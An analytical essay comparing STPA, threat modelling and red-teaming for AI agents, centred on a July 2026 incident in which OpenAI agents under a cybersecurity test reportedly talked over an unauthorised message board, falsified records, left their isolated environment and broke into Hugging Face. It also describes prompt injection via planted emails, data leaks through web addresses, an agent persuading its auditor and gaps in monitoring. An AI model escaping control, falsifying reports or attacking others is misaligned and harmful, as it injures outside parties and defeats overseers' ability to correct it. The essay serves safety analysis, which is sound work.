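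A red team attacks the running agent rather than analysing a diagram of it. For the office agent, it might send 500 emails with planted instructions and see whether the agent obeys any of them. If it does, engineers get a record of the failure that they can replay after every repair. If all 500 attempts fail and are independent, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the success rate of such attacks is about 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 per cent. At that rate, an office that receives 200 such emails a day could still have about one successful attack daily. The limit applies only to emails like those the team wrote.

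The table applies all three approaches to the office agent.

| Danger | Threat modelling | Red-teaming | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys instructions in a stranger's email | Yes | Yes, with a success rate | Yes |
| A thief uses the administrator's password to widen the agent's permissions | Yes | Yes, if the team may attack accounts | Only if the analyst considers attackers |
| The agent reads the salaries and then leaks them through a web address | Yes | Yes | Only if the analyst considers sequences |
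| One particular wording gets past the email filter | No | Yes | No |
| The agent sends a contractor a file without noticing the salaries on its second sheet | Perhaps, as disclosure | Only if a test includes such a file | Yes |
| The agent moves a meeting and tells nobody | No | Only if the scoring covers omissions | Yes |
| The employee learns what the agent did only from the agent | Perhaps, as repudiation | No | Yes |
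| Staff notice trouble, but nobody knows who may switch the agent off | No | Only in a drill | Yes |

Any of the three approaches would prompt a company to look for planted instructions, but only testing would reveal the weak wording. STPA's advantage is clearest for the unannounced meeting, the one-sided feedback and the missing authority, which involve no attacker and no broken part. The table shows what each approach prompts people to look for. An experienced security analyst would think of some of the other dangers anyway, and a careless STPA analyst would miss some of those marked "yes".

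### Security within STPA

William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed a security version of STPA, called STPA-Sec, in 2013. They argued that security teams focus too much on attackers' tactics, which they cannot control, and too little on the vulnerable states of their own systems, which they can. The steps are largely the same as in STPA, but the analyst also includes losses an attacker might want to cause, treats vulnerable states as hazards, and considers deliberate interference when looking for causes in the fourth step.

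STPA-Sec suits agents well. An agent that obeys a stranger's email is partly a victim, partly an attacker and partly a faulty component, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which. The hazard is the same whether a thief, a planted instruction or a careless request put confidential information within reach of the wrong people. Similarly, Mylius's glossary treats "vulnerability" as the security term for a hazard, and he avoids the word "accident" so that the analysis also covers deliberate misuse.

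STPA-Sec does not supply knowledge of attacks, however. An analyst who doesn't know that data can leave the company inside a web address will not learn it from the four types of unsafe control action. Analysts can fill this gap by using STRIDE or OWASP's list as a source of causes in the fourth step, so STPA-Sec complements threat modelling rather than replacing it.

Mylius proposes a wider combination of this kind. One of his tables lists what STPA can contribute to AI companies' safety procedures, and another lists what those procedures can contribute to STPA. Each table has 14 entries, and 13 procedures appear in both. A selection of entries shows how these contributions would work.

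| Company procedure | What STPA takes from it | What STPA gives to it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | The scope and purpose of the analysis | Consequences that may update the threat model |
| Tests of the model's abilities | Facts for the process models | Requirements for tests, where safety depends on a limit to those abilities |
| Emergency procedures | Control actions | Unsafe control actions that call for a new procedure |
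| Monitoring | Feedback for the controllers | Places where feedback is missing |
| Outside scrutiny | Requests (as control actions) and responses (as feedback) | Reasons to ask for an outside check |
| Safety cases | Nothing listed | Scenarios for testing the case's coverage |
| Incident reports | Evidence for or against the predicted causes | Nothing listed |

The exchange between STPA and threat modelling is partly circular. If the threat model sets the scope of the STPA, a danger that the threat modellers overlooked is added to the analysis only if someone happens to notice it while tracing the causes of another. A company can avoid this by having the STPA team list losses and hazards before reading the threat model. Mylius offers the tables as proposals and recommends working through each link with examples, so the tables are not evidence that the exchange works.

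### Whether STPA finds anything of its own

Mylius's own analysis supports much of the sceptics' case. It started from an existing threat model, and he concedes that other systematic methods might also find the causes it identified. Three of his four worked scenarios also support the sceptics. In one, a software bug leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, which ordinary software testing should catch. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work, a risk that a threat modeller would find directly from OWASP's entry on misplaced trust. In a third, the agent hides notes in ordinary files to remember things across resets, which a red team targeting the agent's memory would probably try. Only the delayed shutdown, in which research managers prevail over security staff, lies clearly outside what security teams usually examine. Mylius chose the four scenarios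 to show a range of causes, so one in four is not an estimate of how much STPA adds in general.

Sceptics can also argue that red-teaming provides stronger evidence than STPA. A red team can show engineers a recording of the agent leaking a file, whereas STPA describes how a leak might happen. Carlucci and colleagues call their own scenario types "a set of candidates rather than a complete list". An engineer with one free week will normally, and rightly, fix the demonstrated leak first.

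Defenders of STPA can answer that the overlap is smaller than it looks, because STPA identifies different causes even when the danger is familiar. Mylius lists three causes for the case where an agent persuades its auditor: a channel exposes the auditor to the agent's arguments, nobody else checks the auditor's decisions, and the same auditor keeps working with the same agent. The company could therefore rotate its auditors, a measure that a red team's recording alone would not suggest.

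They can also answer that a red team can only demonstrate failures it can stage. A test of the agent ends once the agent has done something wrong, so it does not show whether people would then notice, decide and act. Carlucci and colleagues describe another danger that is hard to stage, although they found it with FRAM, not STPA. When an agent submits code with an explanation, the reviewer tends to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can do this. The check is then weaker than it appears, even though the agent has attacked nobody and the review procedure has worked as designed.

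A company could run an experiment to measure that effect, or a drill to see who switches off the agent, but somebody first has to think of doing so. STPA is a good source of such ideas. On this view, a company should use STPA's scenarios to plan tests and drills. That seems the most defensible claim about what STPA contributes, and it is more modest than saying that STPA finds things no other method can.

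### What went wrong inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test communicated with each other without permission, falsified some of their own records, left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems by themselves from start to finish. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 joined the attack.

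The company's own part in these events is a better test of STPA than the attack itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report it published the same day show what that part was.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The news did not lead anyone to stop the activity |
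| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alarm followed the failure of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not detect the break-in at Hugging Face | The tests continued |
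| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A further alarm led investigators to the agents | Staff stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In STPA's terms, the table contains at least three unsafe control actions. On 27 June, staff did not stop the run. On 7 July, they restarted the tests after repairing the software but before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. On 20 July, they stopped the test, a week after the break-in had ended.

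The restart was arguably the most consequential of these decisions. The repairs closed the routes that staff knew about, but the agents still tended to look for others, and by 8 July they were communicating again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or what the communication meant. A team had seen the activity in May and responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the company did not get this information to those leaders.

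OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag bad behaviour. It used them on most of its internal coding work but not on these tests, which left another gap in feedback. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from the incident. An alarm also doesn't guarantee that anybody acts, since staff had received one two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue.

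A new rule deals with this problem more directly. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something, so an hour could pass between the finding and the pause. That would be a great improvement on eight days, but the agents could still do a lot in an hour. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of over 500 an hour.

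The test also lacked a feedback channel through which agents could tell the testers that a task was impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and METR reports that some tasks were impossible by mistake. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes them as difficult tasks "without a safe exit", and now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. An analyst who drew the test as a control loop would have had to ask how an agent could report that a task cannot be done.

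### What threat modelling and testing had covered

In its threat modelling, OpenAI identified the danger of agents reaching the network but underestimated the agents. Its technical report lists uncontrolled outbound activity among the risks that the isolation was supposed to address, and the company had tested the isolated environment. OpenAI chose restrictions that balanced security and usefulness, based on what it then understood about the threat.

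STPA would not have corrected that estimate, because it cannot measure what a model can do. An STPA team that made the same assumption about the agents' abilities could have accepted the same isolation. STPA's practice of assuming worst-case conditions might have made the team more cautious, but only if the team had applied it to the agents as well as their surroundings.

OpenAI draws one lesson that resembles the argument for STAMP. It warns that agents can combine weaknesses, passwords and permissions into routes that people may miss when they assess each weakness separately. It also says a company cannot establish its security guarantees once and then rely on them, because changes that seem unrelated can together open a gap. Its remedy is to have red-team agents continually try to break the most important guarantees. STPA could help decide which guarantees those are, and the red team could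 then test whether they hold.

The incident also complicates the comparison between analysis and testing, because the harm came from a test. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The testers were controllers, with commands such as starting, stopping and restarting a run, so an STPA could have covered them too. The same will apply to red-team agents that run continuously inside a company's network.

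### A comparison with the findings of June 2026

Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so we can compare the two. They studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, whereas the incident involved models taking a cybersecurity test with safeguards off, so we should expect an imperfect match even if their method is sound.

| Cause in OpenAI's account | Closest finding in June 2026 | Match |
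|---|---|---|
| Staff saw the behaviour but did not consider it a reason to stop | A controller observes correctly, but its idea of a threat leaves out the actual harm | Close |
| What the team saw in May did not inform the response in July | A signal exists, but somebody receives it late or never | Close |
| OpenAI needed clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run | Public documents name no owner for the power to pause a model | Close, but from STECA |
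| Staff restarted the tests before leaders understood the behaviour | None | None |
| The monitors did not cover these tests | Company documents admit gaps in monitoring | Partial |
| Agents had no safe way to give up on an impossible task | The agent has a task beyond what the company has validated | Weak |
| The isolation was too weak for these agents | Safeguards do not match the model's abilities | Close, but very general |

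The predictions about people matched events quite well. Both published analyses of agents in AI companies predicted that stop commands would come too late, and one did. The reasons for the delay are less certain. In Mylius's scenario, research managers delay the shutdown to finish a valuable task, whereas OpenAI reports that its on-call staff advised that a shutdown was unnecessary. Neither of OpenAI's accounts explains this advice or mentions commercial pressure, though such pressure may still have played a part.

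Carlucci and colleagues list the hazard that an agent works faster than people can detect and intervene. This fits the eight days between the start of the break-in and the alarm, but not the weeks before, when people had a sign that something was wrong and time to act. They also list a system influencing its own evaluation or monitoring. This is a more specific success, because METR found falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale.

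The omissions are as informative about the method as the matches. Starting or restarting the agent is not among the seven control actions in the June analysis, so the third step could not have led anyone to the decision of 7 July. The diagram has only one agent, so it does not show communication between agents. Carlucci and colleagues had compiled a description from company documents whose recognised risks include models that discover unmonitored channels and agents that use communication to get around their restrictions, but they did not make this danger one of their eight hazards.

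Carlucci and colleagues also count only the company's own losses. They would treat a break-in at Hugging Face as damage to OpenAI's reputation or legal standing, but not as harm to Hugging Face. They say they chose this boundary because they thought mixing the company's losses with society's would make the analysis too diffuse. Mylius also drew his boundary around the company, and he left out testing before deployment, so his analysis would not have covered this incident.

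These gaps come from choices about scope, and an analyst could fix each in an afternoon by adding a restart command, a second agent or an outside victim. But knowing what to add is much easier after July 2026 than before, and that is also true for OpenAI's threat model.

### Investigating the incident with CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the STAMP family's method for investigating accidents. Investigators gather the basic facts, draw the control structure as it was, and examine what each controller did and why it seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or gradual change, and recommend improvements. Mylius cites CAST studies of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. He expects that a company with an existing STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly,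 because both use the same control structure diagram.

No CAST investigation of the Hugging Face incident appears to have been published. The three unsafe control actions above are a first step towards one, but they describe what people did without explaining why. An investigator would want to know what the on-call staff understood on 27 June, whether they had the authority to stop the run, what losses a stop would have caused, and who approved the restart.

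Nobody outside OpenAI has published answers to these questions. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, but their task was to study the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, although METR says that any omission important to the conclusions is noted.

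The organisational account therefore comes from the organisation itself, which is still reviewing what happened. The blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but the technical report says that they "could have". The difference would matter to an investigator because "should" suggests that staff knew enough at the time to act.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see how the model changes. Such experiments could explain why the agents acted as they did. Explaining why people let them continue would also require interviews, internal messages and approval records, the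 kind of evidence CAST is designed to use.

### Hazards that fit too many events

It is easy to find matches between an old list of hazards and a new incident when you already know the outcome. The hazard "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities" of the model would fit almost any event in which a safeguard failed, so fitting this incident gives it little support. It would also have fitted if the agents had leaked OpenAI's code, deleted its files or attacked a different company.

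Three of the eight hazards in the June analysis fit the Hugging Face incident reasonably well: the mismatched safeguards, the slow intervention and the system that influences its own evaluation. With hazards this broad, three matches would not be surprising even by chance. As a rough calculation, suppose each hazard is general enough to fit 30 per cent of all serious incidents, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fits a given incident is then 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 per cent, and the chance that at least three fit is about 45 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is only an assumption.

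The same caution applies to OWASP's list. Its entries on rogue agents and insecure messages between agents also fit the incident, and they were published six months before the June analysis. A fair comparison would score both lists the same way and count the entries that fit nothing.

Researchers could reduce the effect of hindsight by mixing accounts of real incidents with equally plausible invented ones. Judges who did not know which were real would match each account to the hazards on several lists, including STPA's and OWASP's. A useful list would fit the real incidents more often than the invented ones. The real incidents would need to have become public after the analysts wrote the lists. With only a handful of cases, the result would be very uncertain.

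Analysts can also make their work easier to test by writing constraints that only specific events would violate. For example, OpenAI's responders would have violated the constraint "Staff must pause a run when agents communicate outside their permitted channels" on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A constraint such as "Safeguards must match the model's abilities" is too general for anyone to check whether a company is complying on a particular day.
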